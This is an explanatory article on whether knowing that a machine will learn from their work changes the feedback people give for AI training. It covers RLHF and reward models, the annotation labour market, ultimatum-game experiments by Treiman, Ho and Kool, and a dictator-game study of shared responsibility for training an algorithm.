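# Does knowing that a machine will consume their work make people give worse feedback for AI training?

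## How human feedback is collected and what its givers know

In AI training, human feedback means the ratings, comparisons, corrections and sample answers that people produce for a system to learn from. Chatbot developers have relied on it since the early 2020s, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly or prefer. The people who supply the feedback, called annotators, are mostly contractors. They usually know that a machine will learn from their work, even when they know little else about it.

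Knowing that a machine will consume their work could change the feedback people give. Someone who comments on a colleague's draft pictures the colleague reading the comments, while an annotator who compares two chatbot answers has nobody in particular to picture. The annotator might skim, report a preference they do not hold, or apply a different standard than they would for a person. They might also take more care, because their feedback could shape a chatbot that many people use.

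Nobody appears to have directly compared how people do the same rating task for a human reader and for a training algorithm. The available evidence is indirect and comes from bargaining games, experiments on lying to machines, field trials on online labour markets, and annotators' own accounts. Judging how well it applies requires knowing what annotators do and what happens to their work.

### From a comparison to a trained model

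Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cover letter, and the chatbot produces two. Letter A sticks to the experience in the user's CV, while letter B reads better but includes a made-up year of management experience. An annotator reads the request and both letters and records that A is better. This record is called a preference label. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) represent each item of such data as a prompt, two responses, and a label of 0 or 1. Developers pool millions of these items.

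Next they train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one letter to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the reward model gives letter A a score of 2 and letter B a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. The standard penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring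 B, so an unexpected label moves the scores further than an expected one.

Liu and colleagues set out a reading in which the 0.73 is the share of the whole population that would prefer A, and one annotator's label is a random draw from that population. A label for B then doesn't prove that the annotator made a mistake, since about a quarter of careful readers might prefer B. This makes it harder to measure whether annotators are doing a good job, because a preference item, unlike a question about whether a picture contains a cat, typically has no true label to check against.

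In the last step, optimisation, the chatbot writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Annotators don't read most of these answers, but whatever the reward model learned from their labels, including errors, affects how it scores them. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot on the labelled pairs themselves, but the annotators' work is the same.

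From the annotator's point of view, a label goes into a file with many others, and nobody replies to it. Any effect it has comes months later, in a product that may not carry the name of the annotator's employer.

### Who does the work in 2026

AI developers buy most of this labour through vendors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among those that recruit professionals for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. In November, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. In August, Lora Kelley reported in *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, that Mercor had 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $4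 million a day in total, or over $130 each on average.

The simplest feedback work still resembles the textbook process. For Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025), Andrew Deck interviewed journalists who worked on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns. One of them, Eliza Partika, worked in half-hour blocks, rating chatbot replies from real, anonymised chats against a rubric, a list of scoring criteria. For a cover letter, she checked that the reply used the experience in the job description, made grammatical sense and struck the right tone. When a user asked about a scientific fact, she looked it up. Her projects mostly paid $17 to $20 an hour, while another contributor earned about $35.

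OpenAI runs similar work on its own users' conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Joseph Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models. Hundreds of contractors on that project rate and criticise the replies, partly to make ChatGPT flatter its users less and present itself less as a person. Anthropic confirmed to Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that it also uses human review (Cornelißen, 2026, *Project Lily*). Other OpenAI projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to a document Cox obtained for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Some of these contractors only review other contractors' submissions, and vendors have dismissed people caught using AI for the job.

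So in many projects a person reads, or at least may read, the annotator's work to check it. An annotator who thinks about an audience has two to consider, the reviewer and the machine that learns from the work.

Expert feedback work has moved away from choosing between two answers. The fullest account is Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), which The Verge and New York Magazine published after interviews with more than 30 workers. Dzieza reports that around the start of 2025, AI companies grew worried that training on general human grading produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether a program compiles and prints the right output. Work in few other jobs can be checked so clearly, so the companies began paying professionals to write down criteria for judging it.

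A rubric for the cover letter might award points for naming the applicant's five years in retail, deduct them for any invented qualification, and cap the length at a page. Dzieza found the work around rubrics split into many jobs. Some people write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and others use them to score chatbot answers. Others write the "golden output", the ideal answer, and may then have to write out every step towards it as if they were a chatbot thinking to itself. Developers sometimes want rubrics only for requests that their model cannot yet handle, so workers also look for "stumpers", prompts that make it fail. In some projects, teams of lawyers or consultants spend days inventing the emails, slides and forecasts of a fictional company, and a second team uses these documents to trip up a model working inside it.

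Developers use material of that kind in reinforcement learning environments, practice settings in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* described vendors hiring specialists in medicine, law and software and building imitations of programs such as Salesforce and Excel. A speaker on Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* divided an environment into worlds (the documents and messages), apps (the imitation software) and tasks, each with a prompt and a "verifier" that scores the attempt. The verifier may be a rubric or a unit test (a short program that checks whether another program works as it should).

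Once a rubric exists, a language model can apply it without a person looking at each answer. Language models also take over some of the plain comparisons. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers against a written list of principles, and its verdicts replace human labels on harmlessness. People still write the principles and the rubrics. If a tired expert writes a sloppy criterion and no reviewer catches it, it spoils the score of every answer it applies to, whereas a tired annotator who misjudges a pair of answers spoils only one label.

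### What annotators know, and don't

Annotators have only a vague idea of what their work is for, although much of the evidence on annotation assumes that they know. Katya, a worker Dzieza interviewed under a pseudonym, wrote prompts, ideal responses and checklists without learning whose AI she was training or what the project was for. Managers spoke of "the client". Ernest, a former online tutor, listened to slowed-down recordings and marked to the millisecond when each speaker started and stopped. He assumed that this would help a chatbot hold a natural conversation, but he did not know. Code names for projects are standard, and contracts forbid workers who find out the customer's name from telling even their colleagues.

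These annotators know that some model will learn something from their work, but not whether it will help a doctor or sell shoes. Any effect of knowing that a machine is learning from them would have to come from that vague belief. A study that vividly describes the system its participants are training tells them more than most annotators are told.

Workers who know they are training AI also draw different conclusions about what that means. Khaleda Khan, who worked on xAI's chatbot Grok, asked herself on the job whether she was helping to make her own replacement, Gretel Kahn reported in Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. But the work convinced Carla McCanna, one of the Outlier contributors in Deck's article, that the models still needed people and would for a long time.

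### Four roles a machine can have

Studies of how people treat machines have put the machine in quite different roles, and applying a result from one role to another requires an argument. The machine can be a partner in an exchange, as when a participant splits a sum of money with a computer program. It can judge the person, as when software scores a job interview. It can be a tool that fills in a form or reports a figure on the person's behalf. Or it can learn from the person's data, as it does when annotators give feedback for AI training. Much of the available research concerns the first three roles.

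An annotator may well deal with several machines in a week. Katya's job interview at Mercor was with an AI called Melvin. Tracking software logs contractors' time to the second and can mark some of it as unproductive, which may reduce their pay. Annotators looking for questions that stump a chatbot test them on the chatbot itself. A worker short of time might hand the task to another chatbot. The client then trains its model on whatever the worker submits.

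A machine's role affects what people have reason to do. With a partner, they can gain or lose money immediately. With a judge, they have a reason to look good because it can reject them. With a tool, they can avoid some of the blame by letting it do the unethical part of a task. A learner doesn't pay them, reject them or take the blame, and the consequences of teaching it badly come later and fall mostly on strangers. If people turn out to be less honest with an automated judge, that is a reason to wonder about annotators' honesty, but it can't be used to estimate how annotators behave.

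### Four ways feedback can get worse

"Worse feedback" also covers several things that need not go together.

The most obvious way feedback could get worse is that annotators take less care. An annotator comparing two letters might read half of each and pick one. In Liu and colleagues' model, the annotator either judges an item carefully, giving an honest draw from the population's preferences, or flips a coin. The fraction of items judged carefully is the attentive share, which they write as η. The coin flips favour neither answer, so their errors average out over many labels. Real inattention may be less random. Someone in a hurry could always pick the longer letter, or the one on the left, and those errors would not average out.

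Dishonest reporting is different, since the annotator may have read both letters carefully. They know that A is better but record B, or tick a box to confirm a fact-check they never made. Liu and colleagues attribute poor labels to causes such as exhaustion, missing expertise and the temptation to save effort when nobody monitors quality, without assuming bad intentions. They contrast their approach with a model by Hao and Duan, in which annotators deliberately misstate their preferences to pull the combined result towards their own interests. The two accounts call for different remedies, because extra labels dilute random ones but don't help against people who all push the same way.

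Feedback can shift systematically even when people remain careful and honest, because they may apply a different standard when they think a machine will learn from it. They might choose the formal letter because they think a machine should be formal. They might also penalize the invented year of management experience more heavily than they would in a friend's letter, because a chatbot could invent experience for thousands of applicants. This shift will mislead a developer who wants to know what users like, but it may help one who wants to know how people think a chatbot should behave.

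Finally, annotators can pass off AI-written answers as their own. Even if these answers are careful, accurate and pleasant to read, they defeat the purpose, because the customer paid for human judgement.

Someone who believes they are shaping a powerful system might take more care over each item, which could improve their feedback, but also shift their answers, which could make it worse. A study that measures only time spent, or only accuracy, can therefore miss the change that matters.

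### The comparison that would answer the question

A clean experiment would give one pool of annotators the same set of paired chatbot answers and randomly assign each person one of two job descriptions. The descriptions would differ only in who or what they say will receive the work. Pay, time limits and checks would be identical.

A fair comparison is hard to arrange because changing the recipient can also change how much each choice matters. Experimenters might tell one group that the person who asked the question will receive the answer they choose, and tell the other that an AI system will learn from it. A choice in the first group then determines what someone receives, while a choice in the second has little effect on its own. A fairer version would tell both groups that their choices will be combined with ten thousand others. One group would be told that a team of editors will use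 the totals to rewrite the chatbot's style guide by hand, and the other that an algorithm will use them to adjust the chatbot. The experimenters can avoid deceiving either group by actually doing both.

Preference items have no true label, so annotators' choices can't be scored for accuracy. Liu and colleagues propose monitoring self-consistency instead, meaning whether an annotator's judgements agree with one another. The simplest test is to show the same pair twice. This measure helps to distinguish a loss of care from a change in standards. If people who work for the algorithm take less care, they should contradict themselves more often, and their choices should drift towards an even split. If they apply a different standard, the split should move while their consistency holds up. These signs would not identify someone who pastes every pair into a chatbot, because the chatbot may be very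 consistent.

Ordinary annotation work cannot isolate the effect of knowing that a machine will learn from the feedback, because people who know this also tend to think that no person will read it. That belief could lower effort even without AI; many people have filled in a form less carefully because they expected no one to read it. An experimenter could separate the two effects by creating four groups, varying whether the recipient is an editor or an algorithm and whether a human reviewer samples the work.

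Low pay and poor working conditions could also explain bad feedback. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, found median pay of $15 an hour. Of the workers who had a target time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. People who answer a union's survey about working conditions may be unhappier than the average annotator, but anyone working under these conditions has reason to cut corners, whether the work is for a person or a machine. According to The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025), when Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, worked at Google, Twitter and Facebook, the data he got from vendors was full of wrong labels because workers were paid very little and lacked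 the relevant background. To avoid these problems, Surge recruited more selectively, checked work more closely and paid around $30 an hour. If that improved the labels, a change of recipient can't be the reason, since the labels were for machines in both cases.

Fear of replacement is the third factor that can accompany knowing that a machine will use the work. In the same survey, 52% of the workers believed that they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% that they were training it to replace their own. Workers who resent this might give careless or even deliberately bad feedback. A developer can raise wages without changing who or what receives the feedback, so a fair comparison should hold wages equal. Fear of replacement is harder to separate out, because annotators can only worry about training a successor if they know that they are training something. An experiment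 that removed the fear, say by using tasks that threaten nobody's job, would isolate the effect of a machine audience. It would also leave out part of how that knowledge affects a lawyer or a screenwriter who writes rubrics for a living.

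## Bargaining experiments in which people know they are training an AI

Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool at Washington University in St. Louis have tested whether people make different choices when they know that an AI will learn from them. They published their first experiments in 2023 and have since written several more papers on the subject. Participants played a bargaining game for small sums, rather than rating chatbot answers, and the experimenters told some of them that an AI would learn from how they played. Those people turned down more unfair offers than the others, which cost them money. They seem to have meant well, but the change in their behavior could still distort training data.

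### The ultimatum game

The game goes back to a 1982 paper by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze. Two players have $10 to divide. One, the proposer, suggests a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the proposer offers $2 and the responder accepts, the responder gets $2 and the proposer keeps $8. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing.

A responder who cared only about money would take the $2, or even $1. Proposers who expected this would offer as little as they could. But *Neural mechanisms underlying social conformity in an ultimatum game* cites earlier findings that proposers offer 40% of the money on average, and that responders reject offers of around 20% about half the time. One prominent explanation is that unfair offers make responders angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

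A responder who wants a fairer AI can also try to train one by rejecting low offers. If the AI proposer learns from responders' choices, turning down $2 today might lead it to offer $4 tomorrow, but the responder gives up the $2.

### The 2023 experiments

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each person played 24 rounds as the responder and received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The screen showed the proposer as an AI in half of the rounds and as another participant in the other half. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair.

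Experiment 1 randomly assigned 110 people to the training condition and 103 to the control condition. The experimenters told everyone that they could return for a follow-up session within a few weeks. They told only the training group that their choices would train an AI, and that they would face this AI when they returned. Before every offer, the training group saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" on their screen. The experimenters did not explain how the AI would learn or what it would learn to do.

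Little money was at stake. At the end of the session, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid the participant 5% of what they had earned in it. Refusing $3 cost 15 cents if that round was picked, and the chance of that was 1 in 24. Assuming that each amount appeared equally often, someone who would normally have taken every unfair offer could refuse them all for an expected loss of 5 cents. In the follow-up session the bonus rose to 15%, so an AI that had learned to offer a dollar more could earn the participant an extra 15 cents. Participants may have refused unfair offers simply to earn more later.

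Experiment 2 tested that possibility with 339 new participants in three conditions. One group of 127 people trained an AI that they would encounter later. Another 107 trained an AI that only other participants would encounter, and 101 controls were told nothing about training. If people reject unfair offers only to get better ones for themselves, the group training an AI for others should have played like the controls.

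It didn't. The table gives the size of the t statistic for each comparison of acceptance rates. The t statistic measures the difference between two groups relative to the uncertainty in that difference, and values above about 2 rarely arise by chance. The last column uses the t statistics and group sizes to roughly convert the result for unfair offers into standard deviations.

| Comparison | Unfair offers ($1–$3) | Fair offers ($4–$6) | Gap on unfair offers |
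|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: training vs control | t = 2.62, p = 0.01 | t = 0.55, p = 0.58 | 0.36 SD |
| Experiment 2: training for self vs control | t = 4.67, p < 0.001 | t = 3.55, p < 0.001 | 0.62 SD |
| Experiment 2: training for others vs control | t = 4.99, p < 0.001 | t = 2.08, p = 0.04 | 0.69 SD |
| Experiment 2: self vs others | t = 0.39, p = 0.69 | t = 1.34, p = 0.18 | 0.05 SD |

All three training groups accepted fewer unfair offers than their controls. In Experiment 2 they also accepted fewer fair offers, but this difference seems to come from the $4 offers, which still give the responder less than half. Acceptance of $5 and $6 offers was similar in every group.

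Experiment 2 found no clear difference between the two training groups. With groups of this size, a real difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations could have gone unnoticed, so personal gain may add a little to the effect. It can't be the main cause, because people who had nothing to gain gave up just as much.

Treiman and colleagues considered another motive that was at least partly selfish. Participants might have trained a fair AI for strangers because they expected strangers to do the same for them. The researchers suggested testing this by removing the follow-up session. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a version close to this, in which the experimenters told the trainers that nobody in the study would encounter the AI afterwards. The results were again very similar.

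That weakens the case for reciprocity, but it also makes the behaviour harder to explain as teaching. If no participant will ever meet the AI, teaching it to be fair benefits none of them. Perhaps people care how an AI behaves even when they can't name anyone it will affect. Or perhaps being told about AI training makes them think harder about fairness, whatever happens to the AI. Kool was open to the second explanation in WashU's news report, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers had not asked participants for their reasons, and Kool said the experiment might simply have brought out people's natural tendency to refuse unfair offers, without much thought about the future.

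### An AI that learns and an AI that bargains

The same experiments also varied whether the proposer was an AI or a person. Treiman and colleagues found no detectable difference in how often participants accepted offers from each, in either Experiment 1 (p = 0.18) or Experiment 2 (p = 0.91).

Most earlier studies had found that people tolerate unfair offers better when they come from a computer, though at least one found the reverse. Treiman and colleagues offer two explanations for why their results differed from most earlier findings. Some of the laboratory studies had personified the human proposer, in one case with an actor sitting across the table, whereas Treiman and colleagues' participants saw only the outline of a head. People may also be less engaged when they play at home on a computer. But the players at home responded to the size of the offer and to the notice about training,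 so a general lack of interest can't explain much.

A larger study supports the same conclusion. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) asked responders for the lowest offer they would accept. The average was 4.17 when an AI made the offer and 4.12 when a person did, a gap of about 0.03 standard deviations. Whether the proposer is a machine seems to make little difference to what people will accept.

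Believing that the other party is an AI matters more when people decide what to give. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over 12 points per round. Any two players could settle the split. All the players were human, but the screen presented some of them to the others as AIs. In mixed groups, the supposed AIs earned about 18% less per round. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind first offered the "AI" 2.4 points on average and the "human" 3.3.

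An annotator, though, isn't dividing anything with a reward model. The 2023 experiments are useful because they separately varied whether an AI made the offer and whether an AI would learn from the responses. Participants were no more likely to reject offers from an AI than offers from a person, but they rejected more unfair offers when they knew that an AI would learn from their responses. A study that measured only how people treat machines as bargaining partners would have missed this effect.

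### Was it the webcam?

The webcam picture appeared only in the training condition. The researchers intended it to remind people that an AI was learning, and it may have done so, but a webcam also suggests that somebody is watching. People who feel watched may act in ways they think look principled, such as refusing a low offer. The 2023 results can't separate the two influences.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five experiments with the ultimatum game, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. The training groups again shifted towards teaching an AI proposer to be fair, whether or not they stood to benefit. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a newspaper report on the work, the researchers removed the webcam icon from the training group's screens in one experiment, and people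 still gave up money to make the AI fairer.

So the effect did not depend on the picture of a webcam. Observation is harder to remove, because an AI can't learn from choices that aren't recorded. The control group's choices were also recorded, but nobody drew attention to it. A control group that saw its own reminder on every round, such as "Choice recorded for research", would show how much of the effect comes from feeling observed and how much from the prospect of training an AI. The distinction may matter little in practice for professional annotators, who generally know that their work is logged.

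### The change outlasted the training

In the 2024 paper, the experimenters also invited people back to play again, two or three days later according to GovTech. This time the experimenters told everyone that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session still played as they had before.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new way of playing had become habitual, which is a strong claim about behavior people picked up in about five minutes. Participants may have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent. They may also have decided, while thinking about what an AI should learn, that $3 out of $10 is an insulting offer, and seen no reason to change their minds when they played again. Or they may not have believed the experimenters. The same rejections could come from an automatic habit or a deliberate change of opinion.

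Whatever the mechanism, the result makes it harder to recover people's ordinary preferences. A developer who worried that awareness of training had shifted its annotators' standards could not fix the problem by telling the same annotators that the next batch was for some other purpose. The result also matters for experiments that compare work done for a human reader with work done for an algorithm. If each annotator worked for an algorithm on Monday and for a team of editors on Thursday, Monday's standard might carry over and hide a real difference between the two. Giving the two jobs to different people avoids this.

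Annotators also do the work for much longer than five minutes. Someone who has spent a year judging what a chatbot ought to say may no longer have a separate, everyday standard to go back to, and the experiments don't follow anyone for that long.

### Teaching against one's own interest

In the 2023 and 2024 experiments, the AI was learning to make offers, so selfish and fair-minded trainers had reason to act the same way. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated the two motives by changing what the AI would learn. In three experiments, they told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to offers, which in a follow-up session would come from the participants themselves or from other people.

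Suppose a participant receives an offer of $2. Accepting it earns them $2 now and trains the AI to accept $2, so when they return as a proposer, they can offer the AI $2 and keep $8. Rejecting it loses them the $2 in the first session and trains the AI to refuse their own low offers in the second. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible should therefore accept every low offer.

Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which shows that people don't automatically train an AI in the way that pays them best. The paper concludes that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train an AI. That follows if money is the only thing worth calculating, but a person could think carefully and still reject an offer because they want AIs to stand up for themselves or don't want other proposers to get away with keeping $8.

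This is mildly reassuring for developers who fear that annotators will game their feedback, since most annotators have even less to gain from a particular label than these participants had from a rejection. It is less reassuring for anyone who hopes that people will think through the consequences of what they teach. For example, an AI that bargains for a user and refuses every offer below $4 would often get nothing, which the user might not want.

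### People who skip the notice

When a company trains AI on their data, most people get much less than a reminder on every round. They usually get a consent form, which few people read. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) based two further experiments on this situation. In Experiment 1, they varied whether participants could opt into AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants.

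Most people opted in, and most did not read the explanation. Those who opted in without reading played much like people who knew nothing about any training. Those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. In Experiment 2, a brief notice and a detailed one led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour. The researchers conclude that telling people about AI training alters the data only when people engage with the information.

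The readers chose to read the explanation. People who do so may be more conscientious, or care more about fairness, and might have rejected more offers even without it. A study could check this by comparing everyone who was offered the explanation, including those who skipped it, with everyone who was not. Both groups would then include people inclined to read it and people inclined to skip it, so any remaining difference would have to come from the explanation.

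Even so, the people who skipped the explanation are important evidence about annotators. They had agreed to AI training, so in some sense they knew about it, but it seems to have made no difference to how they played. Knowing that a machine will learn from their work may have little effect on people unless something reminds them of it when they choose. Annotators certainly know that their work trains AI, but someone like Katya, who never learned whose AI she was training, may be more like the people who skipped the explanation than those who saw a webcam 24 times.

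The finding also bears on whether the earlier results reflect a demand effect, the psychologists' term for participants doing what they think the experimenter wants, as they often do. The earlier participants saw "Offer used to train AI" on every round of a game well known for testing fairness, which was a fairly obvious hint that the experimenters wanted fair play. People who skipped the explanation in the 2026 study missed much of this hint as well as the information about training, so their unchanged behaviour is consistent with either one having influenced the other participants. The return session is better evidence against a demand effect, because the experimenters had by then said that the training was over, but participants may still have thought that the experimenters wanted consistency.

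### Carelessness would have looked different

Did the people who were training an AI give worse feedback? They don't appear to have taken less care. Carried over to the ultimatum game, Liu and colleagues' model of inattention gives

P(accept) = η × p + (1 − η) × ½

where η is the attentive share, p is the acceptance rate when people pay attention, and the ½ comes from coin flips. Suppose that attentive players accept 96% of $6 offers. If the training group had judged only 80% of their offers with care, their acceptance rate would have dropped to 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 87%. Random answers pull every rate towards one half, so acceptance should depend less on the size of the offer.

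Telling people they were training an AI did not make them press keys at random in either of Treiman and colleagues' 2023 experiments. The training groups' choices depended more on the size of the offer than the controls' did, and the groups hardly differed on the most generous offers.

However, the ultimatum game is a poor test of whether people skim when they know a machine will read their work, because it gives them little opportunity to be careless. Each round presents one number, and the whole session takes six minutes. A person can take in "$2" at a glance but has to read a cover letter carefully to find an invented year of management experience.

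It did reveal a systematic shift in people's standards. Whether that makes the data worse depends on what the developer wants from it. For example, a company building a bot to make offers for its customers would want the bot to keep as much of each $10 as it can, so it would need to know which offers people will accept. If people in ordinary play accept 80% of $3 offers and 90% of $4 offers, offering $3 leaves the bot with $7 four times out of five, for an average of $5.60, while offering $4 leaves it with an average of $5.40. The bot should therefore offer $3.

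Now suppose that the company collects its data from people who know that they are training the bot, and that they accept only 60% of $3 offers and 88% of $4 offers. By these figures, offering $3 would earn an average of $4.20 and offering $4 would earn $5.28, so the bot would offer $4. Its customers would lose 20 cents a game, because people in ordinary play accept low offers more often than the people who trained the bot. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way would only make the company more confident in the wrong offer. The percentages are invented, but the shift in acceptance rates is in the direction that Treiman and colleagues observed.

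A company that wanted its bot to treat people decently might be delighted with the same data.

People who behave better while training an AI can still make the AI worse. Treiman gave GovTech the example of a self-driving car that learns from human drivers. If the drivers know this, they may drive with unusual care and stop at every yellow light. In St. Louis, where people often run short yellows, a car that had learned only from these careful drivers might be more dangerous.

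People also won't always use their influence to promote fairness. The 2023 paper cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to be racist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Godazgar and colleagues cite *Partisan by proxy*, a 2026 preprint by the St. Louis team. According to its subtitle, favouritism towards one's own group biases how people train AI. A shift towards fairness at least moves most people in the same direction, but if annotators favoured their own side, the result would depend on who did the labelling.

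Applying these results to chatbot feedback requires a different baseline. The experiments measure how far people's choices shift from those they make in an ordinary ultimatum game, with no AI training involved. Comparing two cover letters for a training set has no ordinary version, since nobody would otherwise be making the comparison. The nearest equivalent is the letter the annotator would choose for their own use. People may well prefer one letter for themselves and think that a chatbot should write the other, but an experiment on offers of money can't show how often this happens.

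### Low stakes and a silent control group

An obvious objection is that the stakes were low. Being fair is easy when it costs 5 cents, and Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when there is more money on the table. At some price the participants would presumably have stopped teaching the AI. This matters less for annotation than it might seem, because annotators usually lose no money by choosing letter A over letter B. But careful work takes time, and an annotator on a flat rate who spends ten minutes checking a claim instead of glancing at it may give up several dollars' worth of work. The experiments show that people will give up a few cents for the sake of what an AI learns, but not that anyone would give up part of a day's pay.

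A bigger problem is that the control group was told nothing about how its choices would be used. The comparison is therefore between a notice about AI training and no notice at all, rather than a notice that a person would learn from their play. Perhaps people want to set a good example for any learner, and would have rejected just as many unfair offers if the learner had been a child or a new player.

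The experimenters could easily add the missing condition by telling a third group that a human proposer will study their choices before making offers to other participants. The reminder on each round could read "Offer used to train a new player", with everything else unchanged. If this group rejected as many unfair offers as the people training an AI, the shift would come from teaching, regardless of whether the learner is a machine. If it rejected fewer, that would be the first direct evidence that people apply a different standard when teaching a machine than when teaching a human.

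The experiments in the series also all use the same game and come from one team. In the 2023 paper, Treiman and colleagues ask whether their result would hold in other games, such as the dictator game, in which the second player cannot refuse. Economists have used that game to study people whose choices train an algorithm, and have varied how much each person's choices count toward the training. Other researchers have studied the ratings and rewards people give a system as it learns, which is closer to what annotators do.

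## Experiments on how much one person's choices count in the training data

On a large annotation project, one person's labels may be a ten-thousandth of the data. An annotator who knows this might conclude that an afternoon of careless work will make no difference to the finished chatbot. Economists call the extent to which one person's choice decides an outcome "pivotality". Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, varied pivotality directly among students whose choices trained an algorithm that then divided real money. The students chose more selfishly when they shared the training with others, and sharing it with one other person had about as much effect as sharing it with 99.

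### The dictator game

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide some money with another, the receiver. Unlike in the ultimatum game, the receiver can't reject the split, so economists treat any money the dictator gives up as a sign of generosity.

In each game, Klockmann and colleagues had the dictator choose between two fixed allocations of points. In one game, the selfish option gave the dictator 940 points and the receiver 150, while the generous option gave them 800 and 510. At 100 points to the euro, the generous option cost the dictator €1.40 and gave the receiver an extra €3.60. The players' interests conflicted like this in 18 of the 30 games. In six others, the "selfish" option was better for both players, and in the remaining six, the choice affected only one player's payoff.

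Both players had first earned the money by searching a grid of zeros and ones for strings of digits, and the dictator had done no more than the receiver to earn it.

### Thirty choices and a thirty-first

Each dictator kept the same anonymous partner and made all 30 choices. The software then picked one of these at random and paid both players accordingly.

In a 31st game, an algorithm predicted which option the dictator would have picked, and the researchers paid both players according to the prediction. This single choice counted for as much money as the dictator's own 30 choices together. The algorithm was a random forest, which combines the predictions of several decision trees that each learn simple rules from examples. It had ten trees, trained on the payoffs in each option, their sum and the difference between them. When the researchers later held back some of the dictators' choices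 as a test, the algorithm predicted 84% of them correctly.

Participants read all this before they started and had to pass a quiz that included a question about where the algorithm's data came from. They earned €14.25 on average, and about half of that depended on the algorithm, so they had more at stake than the few cents in Treiman and colleagues' bargaining experiments.

### Alone, with one other, or with 99 others

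Each dictator played under one of four conditions:

- **Sole trainer:** the algorithm learned only from the dictator and decided for the dictator's own pair.
- **One of two:** it learned equally from the dictator and one earlier participant. Its choice also earned that participant's pair a smaller payment.
- **One of 100:** it learned equally from the dictator and 99 earlier participants.
- **Sole trainer for others:** it learned only from the dictator but decided for a different pair. Someone else's choices trained the algorithm that decided for the dictator's own pair.

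| Condition | Dictators | Selfish choices, all 30 games | Selfish choices, 18 conflict games | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole trainer | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| One of two | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| One of 100 | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Sole trainer for others | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% | 0.05 | 0.38 |

When interests conflicted, sole trainers took the selfish option 66% of the time. Dictators who shared the training took it about 80% of the time, whether they shared it with one person (p = 0.010) or with 99 (p = 0.019). The samples were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The reported standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 26 percentage points for the difference between sole trainers and the groups of 100.

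The last two columns come from a model of how much weight the typical dictator in each condition gave to the receiver's money:

satisfaction = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × receiver's payoff

The weight w equals β when the dictator earns more than the receiver and α when the dictator earns less. A weight of 0 means the dictator ignores the receiver's payoff, 0.5 means both payoffs count equally, and a negative weight means envy.

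In the game above, the dictator is ahead under both options, so the choice depends only on β. The dictator prefers the generous option if β × 360 is greater than (1 − β) × 140, which means β must be above 0.28. Sole trainers had an estimated β of 0.39, so the typical sole trainer would give up the €1.40. With 99 other contributors, the estimate was 0.25, so the typical dictator would keep it.

### Was it responsibility or money?

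Sharing the training also changes how much a choice can earn the person making it. A sole trainer's choice can earn money directly and also influences what the algorithm later pays that person. With 99 other contributors, this second effect almost disappears. Klockmann and colleagues thought dictators might compensate by taking more for themselves in the first 30 games. The extra selfishness would then have been a response to incentives rather than to a weaker sense of responsibility.

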